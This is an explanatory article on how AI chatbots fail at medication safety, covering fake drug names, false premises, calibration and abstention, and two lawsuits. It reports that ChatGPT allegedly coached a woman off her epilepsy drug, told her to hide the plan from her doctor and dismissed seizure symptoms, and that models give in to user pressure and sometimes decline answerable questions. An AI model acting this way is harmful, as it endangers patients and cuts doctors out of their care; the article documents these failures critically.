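People misspell and misremember drug names, and a model can misread them in a photograph. The safest response to an unknown name is to say that no such medicine seems to exist and suggest names the person may have meant. But a model may instead describe the non-existent drug as if it were real, especially if the name sounds like a real drug's.

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, created fake drug names by attaching real endings to meaningless beginnings, such as "dimicillin", which ends like ampicillin and other penicillin antibiotics. They compared these with real drug names and with nonsense names such as "dimiglimto". Ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, answered multiple-choice questions about what each drug was and open questions about whether it worked for a particular condition.

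The models accepted fake drug names with real endings, such as "-cillin", more readily than nonsense words. They often described the fake drug dimicillin as a treatment for bacterial infections, and some even accepted "tablecillin". Specialised medical models were among the worst, and one of them, Meditron3-7B, often treated nonsense words as medicines too. Prompting models to reason before answering made them more cautious about fake drugs but slightly less likely to recognise real ones.

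Guessing from the ending often works, because the World Health Organization assigns many endings to particular classes of drug. To measure how much a model relies on this for real drugs, Mo and colleagues replaced parts of each name and calculated an affix score:

affix score = (P(fake beginning + real ending) − P(nonsense)) ÷ (P(real name) − P(nonsense))

P is the probability the model assigns to the correct description of the real drug. If P is 0.9 for the real name, 0.7 when only the ending is real, and 0.3 for a nonsense name, the score is (0.7 − 0.3) ÷ (0.9 − 0.3), or 0.67. The name's ending alone then accounts for about two-thirds of the model's apparent knowledge of the drug.

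*When a model reads a drug's class from its name—not its knowledge* (2026), from the US research institute Ai2, reports that the institute's open model Olmo 3 showed little sign of specific knowledge of 51% to 59% of the drugs and seemed to depend on the name's ending for another 12% to 18%. The version that Mo and colleagues analysed is small, so leading chatbots probably know more about each drug. Drugs with the same ending can have different doses and interactions, so an answer based on the ending may correctly warn someone who is allergic to penicillin, then give them the dose for a different antibiotic.

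Familiar endings can't be the only cause. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could spot fabricated medicines. Mo and colleagues note that the models mistook Pokémon names in medication lists for real drugs. Appearing in a list of medicines may be enough for a model to treat a word as a drug. Looking up each name in a drug database before answering would catch many of these cases, provided the system doesn't automatically substitute the closest match.

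### False claims in the question

A person may also ask about a real medicine while repeating something false about it, perhaps from a relative or a badly written discharge letter. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested 20 models on such claims with more than 3 million queries. Dennstädt reported in *Medical False Statements* that the models were easier to mislead with false claims in clinical language than with ones that resembled social media posts.

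In one example, a fabricated discharge note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary medical guidance. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, argued in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that how a claim is worded affects these models more than whether it is correct.

A chatbot can usually trust a discharge letter, since most are right, but it should still check the doses in any uploaded document against a drug database, just as it would check a dose the user typed. People often paste in a letter because they don't understand it, and if it contains a tenfold dosing error, a fluent explanation of the wrong dose makes the error more convincing.

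A smaller Mount Sinai study in 2025 used 300 queries, each with one invented medical detail, such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin". Six chatbots elaborated on the false details in 50% to 82% of cases, HealthDay reported. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt greatly reduced how often they did so. The DoseBench checklist suggests that such warnings can also make a model doubt something true, so developers should measure how often this happens.

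Models sometimes go along with a false claim. *When helpfulness backfires* tested how models respond to illogical requests about 50 common and rare drugs sampled from RABBITS. A typical request was to tell people to take acetaminophen because Tylenol was unsafe, although they are the same drug. The models didn't reliably refuse, even when they had the knowledge to recognise the mistake. A consumer who says "My doctor said I can double it, right?" may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks what the maximum dose is.

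### Memory compared with lookup

Giving a model a reliable source usually improves its answers, but it can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Kazemzadeh and colleagues added a lookup step to five of the models they tested on pharmacy questions. The models' scores rose by 7 to 21 percentage points, with the largest gain for a small open model. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 75% to 84%, a gain that could be due to chance. The lookup corrected 28 of its wrong answers but made 15 right ones wrong.

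In the comparison, the models also had AI help in using the database. OpenAI's o3, which scored 89% on its own, chose the search terms, and the lookup service used AI to summarise the results. Some of the improvement may have come from this extra help. The researchers didn't test whether lookup improved GPT-5, the best model.

In *FDARxBench*, Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) tested models' ability to find information separately from their ability to use it. They worked with FDA staff on a set of more than 17,000 AI-generated questions about 700 prescription drug labels. Each question required facts from one or two sections of a label. The models answered from memory, with the whole label, or with only the relevant passages.

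| Model | Question | From memory | Whole label | Relevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | One section | 34% | 55% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | One section | 29% | 54% | 82% |
| Claude Opus | One section | 37% | 56% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1 | Two sections | 52% | 46% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Two sections | 45% | 42% | 81% |
| Claude Opus | Two sections | 39% | 43% | 73% |

The questions are technical, such as how food affects the absorption of a particular painkiller, so the low scores from memory don't apply to everyday questions. The gap between the last two columns is more informative. Both GPT models did worse on two-section questions with the entire label than with no label. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long documents, but the average label has only about 7,700 tokens, which is short for these models. Excessive caution may also contribute, because the leading models declined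 almost all the unanswerable questions but also many that the label answered.

A lookup system has to select the right passages. For one-section questions, the best search method that Xiong and colleagues tested returned the needed passages in its top ten results about 81% of the time. If a model correctly answered 81% of the questions for which the search found those passages, and none of the others, its overall accuracy would be about 65%. Drug labels have standard sections, so a system could retrieve the interactions section whenever someone asks about an interaction instead of relying on a general search.

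Looking up information works best for specific facts that a model may not reproduce correctly from its training. *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* compared GPT-4o with and without access to LiverTox, a US government database on drugs and liver damage. LiverTox scores drugs by how likely they are to cause liver injury. GPT-4o gave the epilepsy drug phenytoin a D without the database and an A, the correct score for a well-known cause, with it.

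Professional tools that cite medical research can still make serious mistakes. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study of OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for clinicians. The researchers found that its answers included a dangerously high drug dose and misinterpretations of research. Someone still has to check that a cited source supports the claim.

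Anyone can also add false information to the open web. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented a disease called bixonimania and posted fake research papers about it, with authors from a non-existent university in a non-existent city. Chatbots later suggested bixonimania as a possible diagnosis after ruling out real conditions. The same could happen with a made-up interaction or dose, so a chatbot should take these facts from a maintained drug database rather than from web search results.

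## What goes wrong over a conversation

In an Oxford-led trial, three AI models named a relevant illness about 95% of the time when researchers gave them the full details of a medical case, but members of the public who used the same models to work through the same cases named one less than 35% of the time. The trial was about symptoms, not medicines, but it shows that a model can do well on test questions and still fail to help the person using it. Users leave out important facts, and chatbots often don't ask for them. In a long conversation, a chatbot may also give in to a user who keeps pressing for a different answer, and the bad advice then influences its later replies.

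### Missing information

Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. For most healthy adults, a few days at the dose on the packet is fine. But if the person has kidney disease, or takes both an ACE inhibitor (a common type of blood pressure drug) and a diuretic (which makes the kidneys remove more water), ibuprofen could cause sudden kidney damage. Someone asking about a sore knee may see no reason to mention the disease or the drugs. Exam questions don't have this problem, because the writer includes every fact the answer depends on.

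The chatbot can ask for missing information. In Kousar and colleagues' dosing test, the newer OpenAI models were much better than GPT-4o-mini at recognizing incomplete questions, but the test offered "ambiguous" as one of three answers, a cue that ordinary chats lack. Users also may not be able to answer the chatbot's questions, since many people with early kidney disease don't know they have it.

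### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people work out what is wrong and where to seek care. They recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024 and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants listed the conditions they had considered and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had supplied the relevant conditions.

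The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot: GPT-4o (340 people), Meta's Llama 3 (343) or Command R+ (314), which searches the internet before answering. The control group (301) could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group provided 600 responses. The researchers also gave each scenario directly to each model 60 times.

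| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants using a chatbot identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, and its odds of identifying a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

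Information was lost both from users to models and from models to users. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, compared with 95% when given the full scenario, which suggests that users often told them too little. In at least half of the conversations where a model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant left it out of the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were correct. Participants had trouble picking out the correct ones, and their final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 39%.

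The same could happen with medicines. A chatbot might correctly list four possible interactions but leave the user to work out which one is dangerous.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants asked leading questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed the answers they got. In two conversations, the model started with a correct answer but added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail.

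Small differences in wording may also have affected the model's responses. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill quickly. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

#### Why test scores didn't predict the results

The researchers compared these results with the models' scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

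They also replaced the participants with AI models playing patients, a cheap way to test a chatbot over a whole conversation. The simulated patients did better than real people, choosing the right course of action 57% of the time and naming a relevant condition 61% of the time. The simulated patients' scores on each scenario only weakly predicted how well real people chose a course of action, and didn't predict at all how well real people named conditions. Simulated patients also varied much less than real people. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action in either all ten attempts or none.

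Doctors can have similar trouble. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with AI help were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. So a lack of medical knowledge probably isn't the only reason the participants struggled.

#### How far this applies to medicines

The percentages don't apply directly to medication safety questions. Someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin has supplied the two most important facts, so a chatbot may do better with that question than with a vague description of a headache. A question about the right dose for someone with several illnesses is more like the trial's scenarios. Omissions could be even more common when people ask such questions at home, because they may not remember the names of their tablets, whereas the trial's participants had all the relevant details in writing.

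The scenarios were also imaginary, so participants had less reason to be careful than real patients, but they weren't frightened or in pain. The models are now outdated. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests but doubt that this will necessarily help real users. The comparison with the control group may have changed too, because search engines now often put an AI answer above the ordinary results.

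### Agreement under pressure

Participants in the trial discussed one case at a time in short conversations. People who use a chatbot every day can return to the same question for weeks, and may dispute the answers or reword the question until they get an answer they like.

Chatbots tend to give in because developers train them partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable and flattering, as Cara (2026) recounts in *A Woman Asked ChatGPT How to Get Off Her Seizure Meds*.

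Once a chatbot has given in, its advice becomes part of the input for later replies. If it writes a plan for reducing a medicine on Monday and the user reports dizziness on Tuesday, the model receives both the plan and the report. A reply that treats dizziness as a normal stage of the plan fits the conversation better than one that calls the plan a mistake.

### Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking lamotrigine, which was controlling her epilepsy. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached her through stopping it. No court has yet tested whether the alleged coaching contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). The New York Times had access to all of Wan's ChatGPT transcripts, so its account of the messages doesn't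 depend on what the family's lawyers chose to quote.

Wan had exchanged more than 270,000 messages with ChatGPT since early 2023, in Chinese and English, and told it she had come to see it as a friend. Lamotrigine had reduced her seizures after other drugs failed, but sometimes made it hard for her to find words. When Amazon laid her off in late 2025, she needed a new job to stay in the United States and feared the side effects would ruin her interviews.

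#### The antidepressant

ChatGPT's advice could get worse step by step, as in an earlier exchange described in the Times report, which ИноСМИ published in Russian as *Девушка доверилась советам ChatGPT о приеме лекарств. Это стоило ей жизни* (2026).

1. In May 2025, Wan asked how a newly prescribed antidepressant would affect her thinking. ChatGPT sensibly suggested asking her doctor about one with fewer effects on thinking.
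2. She asked which drug it preferred, and they drafted a request to the doctor together.
3. The doctor agreed to change the drug but warned that the dose she wanted was probably too low to work.
4. ChatGPT suggested that she let the doctor prescribe the dose he thought right, then start on small amounts by herself.
5. She asked whether she could cut up the tablets without telling the doctor, and ChatGPT said she could.

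*Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that ChatGPT called lowering the dose "self-initiated dosage adjustment" and claimed that some doctors tacitly allow it. Several medical professionals told the Times they had never heard the term. The doctor said he hadn't known that Wan used ChatGPT to write her request, so he had no chance to correct its advice.

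#### Lamotrigine

Wan began asking ChatGPT about reducing lamotrigine in January 2026. It sometimes advised her to talk to her doctor. But the complaint alleges that it eventually wrote a 25-day schedule to take her from 400 mg a day to none, and later sped up the reductions (WPXI, *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death*, 2026).

On 29 January, before she saw her primary care doctor, ChatGPT allegedly told her not to mention the plan. She declined a blood test that would have shown the falling level of the drug, and ChatGPT praised her "very robust avoidance strategy", Cara reports.

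In early February, Wan went silent for several minutes during a phone call with her father, who thought she was having a seizure. The next day she described the episode to ChatGPT and asked whether it might not be very serious. ChatGPT told her not to worry so much about her health.

By 10 February Wan had stopped the drug completely. She reported tiredness, trouble speaking and possible seizures, which ChatGPT allegedly explained as withdrawal. She asked whether to start taking it again and stop more gradually, but ChatGPT told her to stay at zero the next day, according to 凤凰网's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report. She died around 12 February.

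A slower schedule might not have been safe either. Lamotrigine was preventing seizures, so stopping it at any speed would have removed that protection. The right response to a possible seizure was to tell her to get medical help urgently, whether or not withdrawal had caused it.

#### The 158 questions

The Times found that Wan asked ChatGPT at least 158 times about her concerns with reducing the drug. ChatGPT only occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, WPXI reports.

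Even a chatbot that nearly always gave safe advice could fail someone who asked this often. Suppose that it gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time and that its answers are independent. The chance of at least one dangerous answer in n attempts is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance of getting at least one answer that agrees with stopping a medicine is about 10% over 10 attempts and 80% over 158. A person who badly wants to stop may act on that one answer.

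In practice, the answers in a conversation aren't independent. A chatbot that has refused several times may be more likely to refuse again, which would make the overall risk lower than 80%. But if it gives bad advice once, it is more likely to repeat it, so the user may get dozens of dangerous answers instead of one.

#### What caused her death

The official cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Uncontrolled seizures increase the risk, but it can also happen to people who take their medicine as prescribed. Wan's father said she had sometimes changed how she took her medicines before, so she might have reduced the lamotrigine without ChatGPT's help. These facts make it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused her death, but they don't make its reported advice any safer. A patient already inclined to change her own doses is especially likely to act on that advice.

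### Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old college student, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025, according to *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing his parents. His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT recommended a combination of substances on the day he overdosed and suggested another he could add, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).

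The teenager's conversations with ChatGPT about drugs went on for 18 months, according to LegalReader. At first, ChatGPT refused to answer questions about recreational drugs. The complaint alleges that this changed after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 with new instructions about how to discuss drug use (PPC Land, *parents sue openai after chatgpt drug advice killed their son*). It also says that ChatGPT built on his earlier conversations instead of treating each question separately (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*).

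If the complaint is right, ChatGPT could have stopped refusing because Nelson kept asking, or because the new model was more likely to answer from the start. A developer could check which by putting his later questions to the same model in a fresh chat. If it refused there, the earlier conversation was probably the cause, and if it answered, the problem was in the model or its instructions.

Nelson reportedly asked ChatGPT questions that he was afraid to ask elsewhere. A chatbot that simply refuses to answer someone in that position may end the only conversation in which they have mentioned the danger. But a chatbot that keeps them talking by helping to plan their next drug combination is worse than one that refuses.

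### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Times that Wan's death was "incredibly heartbreaking" but involved an early version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. The company said its newer models had improved, 凤凰网 reports. Wan had mostly used GPT-4o, the same model as in the Nelson case.

OpenAI discontinued GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, about a day after Wan died. The model had stayed available for more than nine months after the company withdrew the over-agreeable update. The two cases can't show how the chatbots of late 2026 behave. Newer models score better on single questions, but those scores don't show whether the models would hold firm after weeks of pressure from a user they had been chatting with for years.

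### Warning signs in a transcript

Reviewers of conversations about medicines can look for the kinds of reply that ChatGPT reportedly gave Wan. Some of these replies are harmless in other circumstances, so reviewers need to check what came earlier in the conversation.

| Warning sign | Example from the Wan case | When it may be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot changes its advice after the user objects | It sometimes advised seeing a doctor, then wrote a schedule for stopping the drug | The user has supplied a relevant new fact, such as a doctor's written instructions |
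| It reassures the user about a new symptom | It explained trouble speaking and possible seizures as withdrawal | The symptom is mild and expected, and the chatbot explains when to get help |
| It helps hide a change from a doctor | It advised her not to mention the plan and praised her for avoiding a blood test | Almost never |
| The user keeps raising the same worry | She asked about her concerns at least 158 times | The question is routine, such as a weekly check on when to take a tablet |

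When a chatbot changes its advice, the reviewer should ask what new information the user gave. "My neurologist told me to reduce it and is seeing me on Friday" is a reason to reconsider, although the chatbot can't verify it. "My doctor doesn't care about my side effects" may be a good reason to find another doctor, but it doesn't make stopping the drug any safer.

A reviewer who reads one message at a time can miss the danger. Harrison Dupré quotes a message that acknowledges slow speech and poor sleep, then ends "you must persevere". On its own, it could be encouragement for someone studying for an exam, and it is alarming only if the reviewer knows that the person has epilepsy and is coming off the drug that prevents her seizures.

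Concealment is probably the easiest sign to search for, because the chatbot has to mention a doctor and keeping something from them. But the search has to cover every language users write in. Searching only for English phrases could have missed much of what ChatGPT told Wan.

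## Deciding whether to answer, ask a question or abstain

A chatbot should answer a medication question only if its answer is likely enough to be right to justify the risk of harm if it's wrong. For a dangerous medicine, the required chance of being right can be 99% or higher. The confidence that models report is too inaccurate to show whether an answer meets that standard, so developers also need outside checks and ways to help people without giving a firm answer.

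### The decision rule

Suppose that a chatbot has one candidate answer and must either give it or abstain. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, B the benefit of a right answer, H the harm of a wrong one, and c the cost of abstaining, such as a missed dose or a wait for the pharmacy to open. On average, answering is worth pB − (1 − p)H, and abstaining is worth −c. Answering is better if:

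pB − (1 − p)H > −c

Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(B + H) > H − c, so the chatbot should answer only if:

p > (H − c) ÷ (H + B)

If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good (B = 1, H = 99), the threshold for answering is 0.99 when abstaining does no harm and 0.89 when it does 10 units of harm. Only the ratios between these values matter, so a developer doesn't have to put a price on an injury.

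In 1957, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out this kind of rule, now called the reject option, for machines that read printed characters. In 1970, Chow analysed how a machine's error rate falls as it rejects more characters. Reading a pill's imprint is a modern version of the same problem.

The table shows how the threshold moves with the medicine. The harms are invented, and B is 1 throughout.

| Medicine | Harm of a wrong answer | Threshold if abstaining costs 0 | Threshold if abstaining costs 2 |
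|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin | 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Blood pressure tablet | 99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Blood thinner | 999 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The choice of row should depend on the plausible alternatives as well as the chatbot's best guess. If a model assigns a 95% probability to a tablet being vitamin D, the harm of a wrong answer depends on what the tablet is in the other 5% of cases. That probability is high enough to answer if the only alternatives are other vitamins, but the last row applies if one of them is warfarin, a blood thinner.

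The harm also depends on what the answer leads the person to do. When someone asks whether they can take more paracetamol, a wrong "yes" could injure their liver, while a wrong "wait until morning" usually means a few more hours of pain. If the harm is 99 for a wrong "yes" and 2 for a wrong "wait", the thresholds are 0.99 and 0.67. A chatbot can reasonably give the cautious answer on weaker evidence, but it first has to work out which answer is cautious. For a person with epilepsy who asks about skipping tablets, the cautious answer is to keep taking them.

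### Coverage and calibration

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers instead of abstaining. Suppose a chatbot names all of 1,000 photographed pills and gets 120 wrong. If it abstains on the 200 it is least certain about, and 100 of the errors are among them, it makes 20 errors in 800 answers. Coverage falls to 80% and the error rate among its answers falls from 12% to 2.5%, but the chatbot also withholds 100 correct answers.

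With B = 1 and H = 99, the totals for the 1,000 pills are:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Total value if c = 0 | Total value if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every time | 880 | 120 | 0 | −11,000 | −11,000 |
| Abstain on the least certain 200 | 780 | 20 | 200 | −1,200 | −3,200 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | −10,000 |

Answering every time is the worst policy in both columns. Whether answering selectively is better than always abstaining depends on c, the penalty for abstaining, and the two policies are equal when c is 1.5.

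Abstaining on 200 pills removed 100 errors only because the chatbot's confidence predicted well which answers were wrong. If it had chosen the 200 pills at random, it would have removed about 24 errors, and the error rate among its remaining answers would still have been 12%.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 90% confidence, about 90% of them are right. But good calibration isn't enough for choosing which questions to leave unanswered. A chatbot that identified 880 of the 1,000 pills correctly and reported 88% confidence for every pill would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

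Researchers often measure calibration by sorting answers into groups with similar stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy of group − confidence of group|

For example, suppose a model gives 60% of its answers with 95% confidence and gets 90% of those right. It gives the other 40% with 70% confidence and gets 75% of those right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. The measure weights overconfidence and underconfidence equally, though only overconfidence is likely to hurt someone.

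### How far to trust a model's stated confidence

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical exam questions, and asked them to rate their certainty from 0 to 100 after each answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
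| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 but overconfident. Average calibration error also ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in some subjects.

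A calibration error of 0.10 can come from underconfidence, as when a model claims 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Boie and colleagues equate this error with at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten, which doesn't follow. The figures are still discouraging for medicines, because the best models' stated confidence was off by an average of six percentage points, while the example thresholds for a blood pressure tablet and a blood thinner are less than three points apart. With errors that large, a stated confidence of 99% can't establish that an answer meets a 99% threshold.

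Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues found in *When Confidence Fails* (2026) that GPT-5 was slightly underconfident on 500 questions from the same collection. It was right 83% of the time, and its average stated confidence was 81%. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time, and its average stated confidence was 91%. The researchers then added warnings to the questions. The strongest warning said the information might be insufficient and told the model to answer cautiously.

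With a short warning in the prompt, GPT-4o's confident errors (wrong answers given with more than 80% confidence) fell from 18% of questions to 13%. The researchers concluded that the warnings made no meaningful difference, and average confidence barely changed. The drop in confident errors is still useful, though far from enough.

#### Confidence about images

With a pill photograph, a chatbot must also judge what is visible. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested open models on questions about medical images. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B answered about 80% of one group of questions correctly, but its average confidence was 100%, and its confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. InternVL3-38B was much better calibrated, with 83% accuracy and 87% confidence. But in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one would have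 the higher confidence only about 70% of the time. None of the prompts the researchers tried fixed the problem reliably.

*Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports a similar limit for two small models. On questions that needed several steps of clinical reasoning, their stated confidence didn't indicate which answers were right. Leading chatbots may do better, but nobody appears to have published a test of how well calibrated any 2025 or 2026 chatbot is when identifying loose pills.

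#### Other signs of uncertainty

A developer can also look at the probabilities the model calculates for each token of its answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that these probabilities were better calibrated than the models' stated confidence in every model it covered, although the difference was small for GPT-4o. But Tahermazandarani and colleagues couldn't get token probabilities for GPT-5 because OpenAI doesn't release them.

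Another method is to have the chatbot answer the same question several times and abstain if its answers differ. This catches unstable guesses, but it would have missed the Mayo Clinic errors, in which ChatGPT misread the same three imprints every time. Asking for a new photograph is a better test because it gives the chatbot new evidence.

### Whether models abstain when they should

In a second experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", so every remaining medical answer was wrong. This resembles showing a pill-recognition system a tablet that isn't on its list.

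| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average stated confidence | Wrong with over 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but it was much less confident in its wrong answers, which made its stated confidence more useful for filtering them out. If a developer had blocked every answer with a stated confidence of 80% or less, GPT-5 would have given a wrong answer to 19% of the questions and GPT-4o to 43%. On the original questions, however, the same cut-off would probably have blocked many of GPT-5's right answers, because its average confidence there was only 81%.

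The test is also a little unfair. Removing the right option doesn't remove any information from the question, so a model that would otherwise have answered correctly might pick the closest remaining option instead of the one that indicates a lack of information. "None of these" would have been a better label for that option.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, used GPT-4.1-mini to find and delete the details that each medical exam question depended on, and tested models with and without an option to abstain. Offering the option generally increased models' uncertainty more than deleting the details did. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement.

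Giving models an explicit "I don't know" option makes them more cautious, which is encouraging for developers. However, the option also made them less certain about questions that included all the necessary facts. A model that reacts more to the option than to a missing fact will withhold some good answers, as happened with Kousar and colleagues' dosing checklist.

#### A short list instead of one answer

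To measure uncertainty, Machcha and colleagues used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's probabilities into a list of plausible answers. It could work for pills as follows:

1. The developer runs the system on photographs of known pills and records the probability it gives to each correct name.
2. The developer finds the cut-off that 90% of those probabilities reach.
3. For a new photograph, the system lists every name whose probability reaches the cut-off.

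About 90% of these lists will contain the right name if the new photographs are like the old ones. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15 and the system gives hydrochlorothiazide 50 mg a probability of 0.55, the 25 mg tablet 0.35 and everything else less than 0.10. The list then has two entries, and the system can ask for the last digits of the imprint to tell them apart.

Raising the guarantee from 90% to 99% makes the lists longer. The guarantee is an average over all the lists, so a list with only one name won't necessarily be right 90% of the time.

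#### General tests

Training models to reason at length doesn't seem to teach them when to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers unanswerable questions in many subjects, reports that reasoning training left models worse at abstaining than ordinary instruction training did. The benchmark counts asking for clarification as abstention.

The newest models differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests recall of difficult facts in fields including health, law and software. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. Judging by its published scores, it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, because it declined to answer far more often.

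When they answered, Claude Fable 5.1 was correct about 76% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon about 93%, excluding partial answers. The questions are deliberately hard, so neither figure applies to an everyday question about ibuprofen.

The net score penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one. In the decision rule, that means B = 1, H = 1 and c = 0, which gives a threshold of 0.5. Training a model to do well on this benchmark therefore teaches it to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, which is reasonable for trivia but far too risky for questions about blood thinners.

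### Options short of refusal

A chatbot that isn't sure enough to answer can often ask for something that would make it sure. Suppose that a photograph shows one side of a tablet, and the model has an 85% chance of naming it correctly. With B = 1, H = 99 and c = 10, answering is worth −14 and abstaining is worth −10. Now suppose that a picture of the other side would settle the matter in 80% of cases, raising the chance to 99.5%, and would lower it to 27% in the rest. The chatbot would answer in the first group and abstain in the second:

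0.8 × (0.995 − 0.005 × 99) + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.6

Asking is the best choice unless the request itself costs more than 8.4, and taking another photograph usually costs a few seconds.

By the same calculation, the chatbot shouldn't ask a question if it would give the same reply whatever the user said. The answer to "Have you taken any today, and when?" can change a reply about paracetamol from "yes" to "no". A person's age matters for a dose but doesn't help the chatbot read an imprint. Asking "Are you planning to take this tablet?" is useful because the answer affects how much harm a mistake could do. A mistake that would be dangerous for someone about to swallow the tablet is tolerable for someone who only wants to know which recycling bin the blister pack goes in.

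When the user can't get a clearer picture, the chatbot can give the imprint without naming the medicine. A sighted user can check a reply such as "I read IG on one side and 208 on the other. Is that right?" against the pill and pass the characters on to a pharmacist. Leaving out the name also prevents the chatbot from following a wrong identification with convincing but irrelevant advice. But if the chatbot misreads the imprint and the user doesn't check it, the next search will find the wrong drug.

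A stricter design names a tablet only if a database record matches its imprint, colour, shape and size. Since November 2026, OpenAI has offered developers versions of its models that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). This should help with safety questions, but a pill identifier also needs a catalogue of imprints, because published evidence about a drug doesn't establish which drug a tablet contains.

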